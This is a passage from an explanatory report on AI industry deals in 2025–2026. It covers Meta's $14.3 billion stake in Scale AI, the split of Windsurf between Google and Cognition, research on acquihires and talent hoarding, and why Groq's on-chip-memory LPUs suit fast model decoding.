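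Competitors said they benefited at once. Handshake, which recruits students and graduates, told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight". Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. The head of Turing, another competitor, called neutrality essential. People who wanted Scale's customers made these sales claims in the first days. There is better evidence for Mercor, because a person familiar with OpenAI's purchasing independently described the shift to it. Surge AI competes on the quality of its labelling and ranking work, but Buteau notes in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that less public evidence exists about it than about some of the others.

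Mercor's chief executive suggested that developers themselves might also benefit, saying that many now wanted to employ labellers directly so that their data would never leave the company.

### Scale cuts back and changes its business

In July 2025, about a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14% of its staff, or about 200 people. GovTech quotes Droege as saying that "we ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly over the past year". TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* reports that the unit that prepared data for chatbots went from 16 teams to five, and also notes the reported loss of customers. Both explanations could be true, because Scale may have hired for growth it expected from customers like Google and had too many people without Google's business.

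Droege responded by putting more effort into applications, meaning AI systems built for a particular company or government agency. Scale had started this work before the deal. At a conference in September, he described Scale as a growing company that was moving beyond labelling, with a focus on government, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025).

In July 2026 Scale named Francis deSouza, former chief operating officer of Google's cloud business, as its permanent chief executive. The company expected applications to bring in more revenue than data within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). DeSouza told Axios that he expected demand for labelling to grow as well. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) called the appointment a pivot, a word Droege had rejected a year earlier. In October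 the company announced an office in Dubai (Combs, 2026, *Scale AI establishes Dubai office*).

On 3 December 2026 news came out that Scale had cut dozens more jobs, this time in the team that prepares data for the leading AI developers. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, gives some figures from before those cuts:

| | Before or at the time of the deal | 2026 |
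|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $870 million in 2024; forecast of $2 billion for 2025 | Aim of more than $1 billion |
| Full-time staff | About 1,500 | About 1,300 by mid-year |
| Customers named in reports | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Meta, US government | Meta, EY, Mayo Clinic, Simpson Thacher, US Department of Defense |

Scale survived the deal in better condition than Inflection or Adept. Its staff numbers barely changed between the July 2025 cuts and the middle of 2026, and its revenue target for 2026 is higher than its 2024 sales, but only about half of what it had expected for 2025. Some of Meta's competitors may have stayed or returned as customers. Faisal describes the reduced data team as working for developers including OpenAI and Google, though Meta is the only large AI developer on Sina Finance's list of current customers.

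### Meta's superintelligence lab

Llama 4, the latest version of Meta's main family of language models, was poorly received in April 2025. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then began asking outsiders for advice, including Wang. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the story from a podcast the two men recorded in October 2026. Zuckerberg called Wang, they talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Its first principle was that Meta needed a small number of very good people. It also advised Zuckerberg to be willing to start from scratch.

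Zuckerberg took Wang's advice and made him chief AI officer and head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, named after its goal of AI that is more capable than people. Wang was an unusual choice because he had built a large business but had never been a researcher. Zuckerberg said he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave other labs, and Meta supported the recruiting with very large pay offers. *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), the podcast's own summary, calls the result a "complete talent reboot".

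Yann LeCun, who had co-founded Meta's research division more than a decade earlier and doubted that language models could learn to reason and plan, left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. In June 2026, after Meta had cut 8,000 jobs, Zuckerberg admitted that the company had made mistakes in reorganising around AI, according to International Business Times UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* (2026). The lab was still recruiting. In August 2026 it hired Luke Metz, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, as MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reported.

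On 12 October 2026, sixteen months after the Scale deal, Meta released Muse Wonder, the first of the lab's models that it calls frontier-class. Meta's personal agent, also called Muse, had gone on sale a month earlier and was briefly the most popular free app on Apple's store. In November, Wang said that Meta had held back a Muse model for months and gave this as an example of responsible leadership (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*).

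"Frontier-class" is Meta's own description and amounts to a claim that it had caught up with the leaders. Meta was not ahead of them. In November, Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the magnitude of a mathematical discovery made with Claude, a model from Meta's competitor Anthropic. Even so, Meta was in a much better position than in April 2025.

It is hard to know how much of the recovery was due to Wang. Meta also hired many other researchers and expected its capital spending to roughly double, from $72.2 billion in 2025 to between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, mostly because of AI. It decided on much of this spending before it had any results to show. At the end of 2025, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly took Wang aside to warn him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Another leader might have done as well with the same money, though Zuckerberg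 might not have trusted anyone else with it.

### What the $14.3 billion was for

Access to training data seems insufficient to explain Meta's investment, although Meta's public explanation emphasised it. Meta said that the two companies would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models", and Scale said the agreement would substantially expand their commercial relationship. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want exclusive datasets. But Meta was already a customer and could have ordered more data without buying a stake. Google, Scale's largest customer, spent $150 million in 2024, and at that rate $14.3 billion would have paid for about 95 years of labelling. The stake did not come with votes that would let Meta direct Scale's work, and Droege denied that it gave Meta priority. Scale has since shifted its effort towards hospitals, law firms and government agencies, which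 would be surprising if Meta had invested to secure training data.

Meta may also have wanted to deprive its rivals of a neutral supplier. The rivals did leave, and they had to move their work at a time of intense competition. But the market was hard to corner, because OpenAI had found alternatives before the deal and other suppliers were ready to take Google's work in the same week. Meta also had a financial interest in keeping Scale's customers, because it owned 49% of the company.

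Jaiswal and colleagues raised the related possibility that Zuckerberg could gain an "inside track" on what data his rivals wanted. That would have required the rivals to remain Scale customers. Wang did bring years of knowledge about what other developers had been ordering, which may have been useful for a few months, until their plans changed.

The deal is best explained as a payment for Wang and the few people who came with him. Zuckerberg's account is almost entirely about finding someone to rebuild the team, and Wang still runs the lab. Meta went ahead even though it could have foreseen that Scale would lose customers. It could have tried to hire Wang with a salary alone, but he would have had to abandon his investors and staff for one of Scale's customers. Paying the shareholders removed that obstacle, and as a founder Wang presumably received a good part of the cash.

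The strongest objection is that Meta also received shares, and recorded 96% of the price as their cost. What it paid for the people depends on how much those shares were really worth:

| Value of all of Scale | Value of 49% | Left over from $14.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $13.8 billion (May 2024 funding round) | $6.8 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $25 billion (reported as possible before the deal) | $12.3 billion | $2.0 billion |
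| $29 billion (set by the deal itself) | $14.2 billion | $0.1 billion |

The last row is the least informative, because Meta's own payment produced the valuation. The Information described its slightly lower figure of $28 billion as "including the cash invested", and that cash went to shareholders. Without it, the business comes to about $13 billion, close to the 2024 value. On that basis, Meta paid roughly $7.5 billion for Wang, his colleagues and any advantage in data, nearly three times the reported price of the Character.AI deal. That would be a very large sum for a few people, but it is about 5% of Meta's expected capital spending for 2026, so Wang would only have to make that spending slightly more effective to justify it.

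The sum Meta paid for people and data may turn out to be higher. In December 2026 Scale's last confirmed valuation was still the $29 billion from Meta's purchase. If a new investor valued the company at $10 billion, Meta's stake would be worth $4.9 billion, and the other $9.4 billion of the purchase price would have gone on people and data.

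## July 2025: the division of Windsurf and the price of AI researchers

In July 2025, a month after Alexandr Wang left Scale AI for Meta, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a code-editor company, and hire roughly 40 of its 250 employees. Windsurf's staff had spent the previous two months expecting to share in a $3 billion sale to OpenAI. Three days after the Google deal, Cognition, a smaller start-up, agreed to buy the rest of the company.

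### OpenAI's planned purchase

MIT classmates Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen founded Windsurf in 2021 as Codeium and renamed it in April 2025. By July it had hundreds of thousands of daily users and annualized sales of $82 million, and its revenue from business customers was doubling every quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI had first approached Anysphere, which makes the competing editor Cursor, but Anysphere did not want to sell.

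OpenAI turned to Windsurf instead, and in early May Bloomberg reported that the two companies had agreed on a price of $3 billion, about 37 times those annualized sales. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that Mohan promised a "big announcement tomorrow" the same day, but none came the next day.

Microsoft was the main obstacle to OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf. OpenAI's partnership agreement required it to share information about Windsurf's product with Microsoft, and Windsurf's executives objected because Microsoft sells a competing coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. According to Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal* (2025), OpenAI asked for an exception like the one it had obtained for IO, the hardware company of the designer Jony Ive. Microsoft had agreed to the IO exception because it had no plans to make such devices, but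 it refused to grant one for Windsurf.

Microsoft may have had other reasons to be uncooperative. ITPro's *OpenAI's plan to acquire AI coding startup Windsurf ended in disaster* describes a wider dispute between the two companies over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit structure and over Microsoft's control of its computing resources. OpenAI's executives had reportedly considered accusing Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour.

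The delay hurt Windsurf. Siegler (2025) recounts that Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with OpenAI's, did not want to give Windsurf its latest models while Windsurf was selling itself to OpenAI. Siegler also finds it odd that Windsurf seemed to care more than the other parties about keeping Microsoft out, since Windsurf's owners were about to receive $3 billion.

### 11 to 14 July

On Friday 11 July OpenAI confirmed that its exclusivity period, during which Windsurf could not pursue other offers, had expired. Google announced the same day that Mohan, Chen and some of their colleagues were joining Google DeepMind to work on agents that write code, according to *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (Garfinkle, 2025). The $2.4 billion price came from unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025).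 Google said only that it was not taking a stake in Windsurf.

Jeff Wang, Windsurf's head of business, became interim chief executive of a company that had lost, in his words, "our founders and our research team". Cognition, which sold Devin, an agent that takes on whole programming tasks with little supervision, called after 5 p.m. that day. Investors had valued Cognition at $4 billion in March. The two companies worked through the weekend and signed on Monday morning, according to *Cognition AI to Acquire Windsurf After Google Licensing Deal*. Cognition got the product, the brand, the intellectual property and everyone Google had not hired. Wang said in the announcement that Windsurf was "friends with Anthropic again", according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*.

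Cognition did not disclose the price, but *More details emerge on how Windsurf's VCs and founders got paid* (Temkin, 2025) cites two people who put it at $250 million. If they were right, Cognition paid about a tenth of what Google had paid three days earlier, for about five times as many people and a working business. Windsurf had more than $100 million in cash after Google's deal. If it still had that cash when Cognition bought it, the business itself cost Cognition less than $150 million, or under twice its annual sales.

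The fall from 37 times sales partly reflects what Google had taken. It must also reflect the hurry, because the customers and the remaining engineers could leave at any time. Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups, expected in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* that customers were already looking for another coding tool.

Google's $2.4 billion deal did not need a Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) filing because it was structured as a licence-and-hire deal. Cognition's deal was an ordinary purchase above the reporting threshold, so it may have needed a filing if Cognition was large enough. If so, only Cognition, the smaller buyer in the less valuable deal, would have had to wait for government review.

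### Who was paid

According to Temkin's sources, about half of Google's $2.4 billion went to investors. The other $1.2 billion or so was pay for the roughly 40 people Google hired, and a large part of it went to Mohan and Chen.

Investors did almost as well as they would have in a sale. Greenoaks, which owned 20% of Windsurf, received about $500 million on an investment of $65 million. A 20% shareholder would have received that much if the whole company had sold for $2.5 billion. The founders and staff owned most of the other shares, and Google seems to have delivered their half of the value largely as pay, which only the people it hired could collect.

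Employees who had joined within the past year got nothing from Google's deal. Start-up staff usually earn their shares over four years, with none in the first year, which is known as a one-year cliff. Many contracts include a clause that speeds up this vesting when someone buys the company, but Carta pointed out that a licence isn't a purchase and so doesn't trigger it. In an update, Carta's *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All* reported that staff with vested shares would be paid for them, and that most of Windsurf's employees had not reached the one-year mark.

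Some of the people Google hired also had reason to complain. Google cancelled their existing share grants and restarted their vesting, so they would have to stay another four years to collect the full amount.

| Group | OpenAI's purchase (lapsed) | Google's deal | Cognition's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Share of $3 billion | $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion | Undisclosed |
| Founders | Share of $3 billion | Large part of $1.2 billion in pay | Undisclosed |
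| Others hired by Google | Expected a payout | Rest of the $1.2 billion, with vesting restarted for some | Undisclosed |
| Staff left behind, over a year's service | Expected a payout | Payment for vested shares | Faster vesting |
| Staff left behind, under a year's service | Expected a payout | Nothing | Cliff waived, faster vesting |

Cognition promised that every employee would gain financially from its purchase, but the amounts were probably much smaller than staff had hoped for in May. A hypothetical engineer who joined in October 2024 with options on 0.05% of the company would have received up to $1.5 million from a $3 billion sale, nothing from Google's deal, and $125,000 from an equal division of Cognition's reported $250 million among all shares, before taxes and the cost of exercising the options. The last figure assumes that the investors did not claim their money back first. They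 had put in about $243 million, nearly all of Cognition's reported price, so staff could gain much only if Google's payment had already settled the investors' claim or the investors gave it up.

### The quarrel over the $100 million

Several of Temkin's sources said the cash left in Windsurf could have paid all the remaining staff, including recent hires, at the per-share value of Google's deal. That works out at roughly $500,000 each for about 200 people. One source said the company would then have had to close, because it would have had little money, no founders and no investor willing to provide more. Another said it could have paid everyone and carried on. The sources also disagreed about whether the investors alone had left the money in the company or the founders had contributed equally.

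The investor Vinod Khosla wrote that Windsurf and others were "really bad examples of founders leaving their teams behind" and that he would not work with Windsurf's founders again. People often join a start-up for less salary than a large company would pay because they expect to be paid for their shares when the founders are. A deal can defeat that expectation without breaking any contract. Danco (2025), in *A startup is a bundle, and Windsurf broke the bundle*, argues that the deal separated the interests of founders, staff and investors, though he says he has no inside information.

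Khosla's threat could deter some founders, since they need investors and staff for their next company, but Mohan and Chen had already been paid. Contracts would protect employees better. A start-up could agree in advance that a large licence combined with the founders' departure counts as a sale, which would speed up vesting for everyone. Buyers would then have to pay more or leave less for the founders. Cognition's purchase repaired some of the harm within three days, but Windsurf's staff could not have counted on another buyer calling that Friday afternoon.

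### Windsurf inside Cognition

Buying Windsurf more than doubled Cognition's recurring revenue and brought it over 350 business customers, according to Huxiu's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026). Windsurf had $82 million in annualized sales, so Cognition's own must have been smaller. The combined revenue from business customers rose by more than 30% in the next seven weeks.

Cognition also got a product that developers could use as they worked. Devin had attracted a lot of attention in 2024 as the "first AI software engineer", but in one outside test it completed only three of twenty real tasks. Huxiu argues that Devin suited tasks it could do alone and that could be checked afterwards, while Windsurf suited work where programmers wanted to keep control.

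On 2 June 2026 Cognition renamed the Windsurf editor Devin Desktop. It rewrote the built-in agent from scratch and planned to retire the old one, Cascade, a month later, according to Cognition's *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* (2026). Existing users kept their plans and extensions. The editor can now also run other developers' agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Agent.

Cognition's annualized revenue was $492 million in May 2026 and almost $900 million by September, when investors valued the company at $48 billion, according to Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026). On 3 December Cognition (2026) announced a valuation of $78 billion and annualized revenue of more than $1.4 billion. Cognition and Windsurf together had less than $164 million in annualized revenue when they combined, so nearly all of the revenue came later, and Cognition credits Devin for most of it.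 Windsurf probably helped most at the start, when Devin was still unreliable and Cognition needed customers, and the reported price of $250 million looks low for that help.

### Why buy a team

Google was hiring while its competitors were making very large offers. Meta had already hired more than ten researchers from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*. *Cognition AI to Acquire Windsurf After Google Licensing Deal* mentions pay packages of up to $100 million. Such a package differs from a salary because it can consist largely of shares that vest over several years and that the researcher loses by leaving before then. The $1.2 billion that Google set aside for Windsurf's people also covered several years.

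Google could have approached the 40 separately and paid Windsurf's investors nothing if money alone could attract researchers. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020), a study of start-up acquisitions, explains that a company might prefer to take a whole team because people who have worked together know each other's strengths and divide the work accordingly. Kim cites research on founding teams and groups of inventors in which unexpectedly losing one member led the others to perform much worse for a long time.

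A buyer also can't easily tell from outside who was responsible for a good product. If it recruits three people from a group of ten, it may miss the one whose work mattered most. Hiring the whole group avoids this problem, though the buyer also gets anyone who contributed little. Google hired only some of Windsurf's staff, but Jeff Wang's description suggests that it took more or less the whole research team.

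A single deal was also faster than forty separate negotiations, which would have given OpenAI, Meta and Windsurf itself time to make counter-offers. Google's licence, like Microsoft's from Inflection, let the recruits use what they knew without risking a lawsuit over trade secrets.

*Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) shows that a company may also buy a start-up to close down its main competitor for a particular kind of worker. With one fewer employer bidding for their skills, these workers have to accept lower pay. This seems to fit July 2025 poorly, because several rich companies wanted the same people and Cognition kept Windsurf running. It could apply better in a narrow speciality with only two or three employers.

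### Whether acquired staff stay

Employees can resign after their company is acquired. Kim measured how often they do, using US Census Bureau records that link workers to employers. The sample covers 3,700 acquisitions made between 1990 and 2011 of high-tech start-ups less than ten years old, with 230,000 acquired workers. It also includes 1.6 million people whom the same buyers hired directly in those years.

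Start-up staff may be younger or better paid than other recruits, so Kim matched each acquired worker with ordinary hires who joined the same company in the same year and were similar in age, sex and previous earnings. The main analysis leaves out founders and the earliest employees, who may have had a say in the sale, and people who stayed with the buyer for less than two quarters.

In the year after the acquisition year, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap narrowed later. Kim argues that ordinary hires choose their employer, while most acquired workers learn who their new employer will be when the deal is announced. Those who dislike the new company soon realize it and leave, and those who remain are more like the ordinary hires.

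Kim tested this by looking at where each company's former employees had gone. If many had moved to start-ups, the company probably attracted people who liked working in them. Acquired workers were about 50% more likely to leave in the first year if their old employer scored higher on this measure than the buyer. This gap made no difference among ordinary hires. High earners also left more often, so buyers tended to lose the people they had most wanted.

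The records do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, a serious limitation because buyers often cut jobs after a deal. However, Kim found that acquired workers who left were not much more likely than other leavers to become unemployed, which suggests many went to jobs they preferred. These figures are from a 2020 draft. The published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), also finds higher turnover among acquired workers. The gap was smaller where people had worked at the start-up for longer, where its founders stayed together or where the buyer kept it as a separate unit.

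Google's recruits from Windsurf were probably more likely to stay than the acquired workers in Kim's data. Each of them had accepted an offer, their founders came too, and many would lose a lot of money by leaving. But highly paid people like them left most often in Kim's data, and competitors were eager to hire them. The 200 people who went to Cognition were more like Kim's sample. They moved without their founders and learned of their new employer over a weekend, although they were joining another start-up, where a mismatch was less likely.

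Staff who leave can also become competitors. *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (Kim, 2020), a second study of the same Census data, found that acquisitions substantially increase the rate at which employees start their own companies. Recruiting News Network's *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (2024) gives the example of Hybritech, a San Diego biotechnology company that the drug maker Lilly bought in 1986. Most of Hybritech's senior managers soon left, and former employees founded companies that competed with Lilly.

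### Hiring people to keep them from a rival

A buyer may gain from hiring people even if it has little use for them. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023) model this behaviour, which they call talent hoarding, in *Startup Acquisitions*. In the model, two companies compete in one market and a start-up operates in another, so neither company would buy it to remove a competitor. The start-up's staff may fit well or badly with each company, and each company knows only its own fit. One company can make an offer before the other.

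In a hypothetical example, two competing companies each earn $100 million, and a start-up earns $10 million and would sell for that amount. If a company with a good fit buys it, the buyer's profit rises to $125 million and its competitor's falls to $80 million. With a bad fit, the buyer's profit rises only to $105 million. After paying $10 million for the start-up, the buyer has $95 million, $5 million less than if it had done nothing.

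Suppose the first company is a bad fit. If it does nothing, the second company might be a good fit and buy the start-up, which would cost the first company $20 million. Buying the start-up at a certain loss of $5 million is therefore worthwhile for the first company if the chance that the second is a good fit is at least 5/20, or 25%. The first company then buys a team it can't use well. The staff would have been more productive at the start-up, and more productive still at the second company.

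Consumers may lose as well, because the start-up's product disappears. Benkert and colleagues mention the mapping app Zenly, which had more than 15 million daily users when its parent company shut it down. Suppose the two companies' products are worth $50 million to consumers and the start-up's is worth $10 million, for a total of $60 million. A good-fit purchase raises the value of the companies' products to $65 million, and a bad-fit purchase raises it to $55 million. Consumers then lose on average when the chance of a good fit is between 25% and 50%. Below 25%, companies with a bad fit don't buy. Above 50%, the gains from good fits outweigh the losses from bad ones. A regulator who can't tell a good fit from a bad one would therefore find it hard to write a sensible general ban.

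Hoarding also affects jobs, because companies hire more people than they can use well and may dismiss more of them in a downturn. Hoarding people is worse than hoarding technology, because a company can license software that does not suit it to someone who needs it. Google's licence to Windsurf's technology was non-exclusive, so Cognition could use the same code, but each researcher could work for only one of the two companies.

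The model fits Windsurf badly in other ways. Benkert and colleagues had obscure start-ups in mind, and they cite FTC figures in which about 65% of large technology companies' unreported deals cost less than $25 million. They find less hoarding when buyers bid at the same time, when the start-up can demand a high price or when there are many competitors. Windsurf was well known in its field and had just received a $3 billion offer. Google gained from keeping Mohan's team out of OpenAI, but the hire would count as hoarding only if the team did worse work at Google than it would have done elsewhere. Google had an obvious use for the team because it had its own coding products to improve.

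### What a price per employee measures

Dividing a deal's price by the number of people hired gives an average that is easy to compare and easy to misunderstand. Windsurf has four plausible ones:

| Payment | Amount | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's planned purchase | $3 billion | 250 | $12 million |
| Google, everything | $2.4 billion | 40 | $60 million |
| Google, pay only | $1.2 billion | 40 | $30 million |
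| Cognition's purchase | $250 million | 200 | $1.25 million |

The 200 people in the last row were also in the first. The nine-tenths fall in price over two months reflected the departure of the founders and research team and the company's troubles, rather than an equivalent fall in the value of those employees' skills. OpenAI's price had also included a fast-growing product.

The $60 million is the best estimate of what each recruit cost Google, if Google had no other use for the licence. Half of that went to investors, so the recruits received much less. The $30 million is closer to their pay, but it averages very unequal amounts. If Mohan and Chen took half of the $1.2 billion, the other 38 people would have averaged about $16 million, or $4 million a year over four years. Most of them would have received less if a few senior researchers took the largest shares. Anyone who left early would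 lose part of the money, so Google's final cost may be lower.

An average can still be useful for comparing deals of the same form. Microsoft reportedly spent more than $1 billion, including pay, to hire most of Inflection's 70 employees in 2024, or at least $14 million each. Google's average of $60 million was about four times as much. That may be because the price of AI researchers had risen, but Google was also more selective. If it had hired all 250 of Windsurf's employees for the same $2.4 billion, the average would have been $9.6 million.

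## Autumn 2025: why chips for running models became valuable

By autumn 2025 large technology companies were paying for chip designs as well as researchers. In September Nvidia, which makes most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run AI models, spent more than $900 million on the leaders and technology of Enfabrica, a networking start-up. In December it agreed to pay $20 billion for Groq's leaders and technology. Groq's chips could do one part of a GPU's work with much less delay, and customers had begun to pay extra for speed.

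### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage, called prefill, it processes all the tokens in a user's prompt together. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

To produce a token, the chip has to multiply the model's weights, the parameters set in training, by numbers derived from the text. A GPU keeps the weights in memory chips beside the processor and has to fetch them. During prefill, a single fetch can serve every token in the prompt, but during decode the GPU has to fetch the weights again for each new token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that decode performs only about two arithmetic operations for each byte of weights it reads.

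A GPU can do far more than two operations in the time it takes to read a byte. Nvidia's A100, an older model, can do about 195, based on the specifications listed in *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026). With a single user, about 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity is therefore idle during decode. The mismatch grew between 2012 and 2022, when one measure of arithmetic speed on Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold but memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, rose only 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

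Memory bandwidth limits how fast a GPU can generate tokens, however fast its arithmetic is. For a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, the GPU has to read 70 GB for every token. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.35 TB a second, according to NeuraPlus AI's *What is Groq chip*. At that rate, it can generate at most about 48 tokens a second (3,350 GB ÷ 70 GB), or one every 21 milliseconds.

Operators can raise the limit by splitting the model over several GPUs, so that each reads only its share of the weights. They can also have a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them together, which may yield more than one token each time the weights are read.

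Real systems run somewhat slower than the limit allows. In Usami and colleagues' tests, an A100 ran a model with about 13.5 GB of weights. The chip's memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB a second implies at least 8.4 milliseconds per token, but the measured time was 12 to 14 milliseconds.

### How Groq's chip works

Groq avoided separate memory by putting the weights on the processor chip itself. Its first-generation language processing unit (LPU) has 230 MB of SRAM, a kind of memory that is very fast but takes up a lot of space. According to Groq (2024), the chip can read this memory at up to 80 TB a second, about 24 times the H100's rate. But no single LPU can hold a large model:

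| | Nvidia H100 | First-generation LPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 0.23 GB |
| Bandwidth | 3.35 TB a second | 80 TB a second |
| Chips needed to hold 70 GB of weights | 1 | 305 |
| Time to read 70 GB at one chip's speed | 21 milliseconds | 0.9 milliseconds |

The last row assumes that the LPUs work one after another, each reading its own small part of the model. Groups of LPUs can also work at the same time, which would make the reading even faster. Most of the delay then comes from other things, such as passing data between chips.

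StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* compares the arrangement to an assembly line. Groq's compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chips, divides the model into stages and assigns each stage to a group of LPUs. Each group keeps its own weights, passes only intermediate results to the next group, and can then start on a token for another user.

The LPU's compiler also fixes in advance what every part of the chip will do in each clock cycle, including when data will arrive from another chip, so LPUs don't lose time coordinating with one another. A GPU assigns data to its units while it is running, so the time a task takes can vary. However, the fixed schedule makes LPUs rigid. Usami and colleagues explain that a program compiled for a certain number of simultaneous requests has to run with exactly that number. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference*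 (2025) adds that the design is less flexible when model architectures change quickly.

The LPUs send data directly to one another, without separate router chips. *SHIP* (Bitar, Vellora Vayalapra and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective by former Groq engineers now at Nvidia, describes groups of eight fully connected LPUs arranged in a long line. Each group also connects to the four groups before it and the four after it, so the system can skip a group that breaks down. Data takes 300 nanoseconds to get from one LPU to the next, while exchanges among GPUs typically take 1,000 to 10,000. Nvidia's B200 GPU can send far more data per second, 1,800 GB against the LPU's 235, but LPUs exchange small messages during decode, so short delays matter more than high bandwidth.

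### Serving many users at once

GPUs make up for their slower memory by batching, or working on many users' answers together. The GPU reads each weight once and uses it for everyone's next token. This works well until the context cache gets too large. The cache stores intermediate results for all the text so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every token. Each user needs a separate cache, and the GPU has to read all of them at every step.

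Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that the cache of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes up 1.3 GB for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000. Suppose a provider runs the 70 GB model from the earlier example on eight H100s, which together have 640 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 26.8 TB a second. If each user's text is 4,000 tokens long, and the GPUs lose no time exchanging data, the limits are:

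| Users | Data read per step | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 376 | 376 |
| 32 | 112 GB | 240 | 7,700 |
| 400 | 590 GB | 45 | 18,200 |

With 400 users instead of one, each answer arrives about eight times more slowly, but the same machine produces 48 times as many tokens. If the machine costs the same to run either way, each token costs one forty-eighth as much. But with texts of 128,000 tokens, the machine's memory would only have room for 13 users at once, and most of this saving would disappear.

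LPUs gain less from batching because they have so little memory. The 305 chips that hold the weights are already full, and every additional user with a 4,000-token text needs nearly six more LPUs just for the cache. One additional H100 could hold the caches of about 60 such users. Bitar and colleagues report that Groq typically used 576 LPUs to run gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which left slightly more than half of their combined memory for caches. A provider with many customers who can wait should therefore usually choose GPUs, while LPUs suit customers who will pay more for a fast answer.

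Mixture-of-experts models complicate the choice. They divide much of the network into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Mixtral, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token. For a single user, this cuts the data read from memory by almost three-quarters. But the provider still has to keep the whole model in memory, which takes many LPUs.

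Batching is also less effective with mixture-of-experts models. Different users' tokens need different experts, so the GPU ends up reading most of the model while each expert serves only a few users. This favours chips with fast memory, and Bitar and colleagues found that Groq's system worked best when it ran each token's experts separately. But a GPU provider with enough users can offset the problem. *LIMINAL* (2025) finds that with a large batch and short texts, arithmetic can become the limit for DeepSeek-V3 even on a chip with conventional memory.

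### What tests have shown

Usami and colleagues provide some of the best independent evidence on LPUs, using machines at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. They ran Llama 2 7B, a small model, on 72 LPUs and on a single A100:

| | One A100 | 72 LPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Time to process a 1,600-token prompt | 0.10 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Time per generated token, one user | 12–14 milliseconds | 3 milliseconds |
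| Tokens a second, one user | 73–84 | 328–336 |
| Tokens a second in total, 32 users | 553–2,144 | Not possible |

The 72 LPUs generated text four times as fast as the GPU, but the GPU's total output was higher once it served more than four users. These results confirm that Groq's chips have shorter delays, but they probably understate what its cloud service could do. Groq's own service handled many requests at once and read prompts in larger pieces, while the software at Argonne handled one request at a time and read prompts one token at a time.

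Groq's engineers published more favourable results. Bitar and colleagues cite a month of data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many providers, in which Groq answered faster on average than the next two fastest providers for each model shown. They also ran a 235-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen3 on LPUs and on a machine with eight B200s. With traffic designed to resemble that of Groq's customers, the LPUs had less delay and a higher total output.

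The LPU system in that comparison was far larger, as its 95 stages of 16 chips implies 1,520 LPUs. Bitar and colleagues put the power a data centre has to provide at 388 watts per LPU and 1,788 watts per B200. By those figures, the LPUs needed about 590 kilowatts and the GPUs about 14, so the LPUs would have had to produce 41 times as much text to match the GPUs' output per watt.

Groq's case on energy has a basis in physics. Patel and Singh estimate that fetching data from separate memory uses 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as reading it on the chip. But a GPU with a full batch spreads the energy used by each fetch over many users, and a system with hundreds of LPUs also has to power their connections and host computers. Bitar and colleagues acknowledge that LPU systems do not match the peak efficiency of Nvidia's GPUs, but argue that simpler hardware makes up part of the difference.

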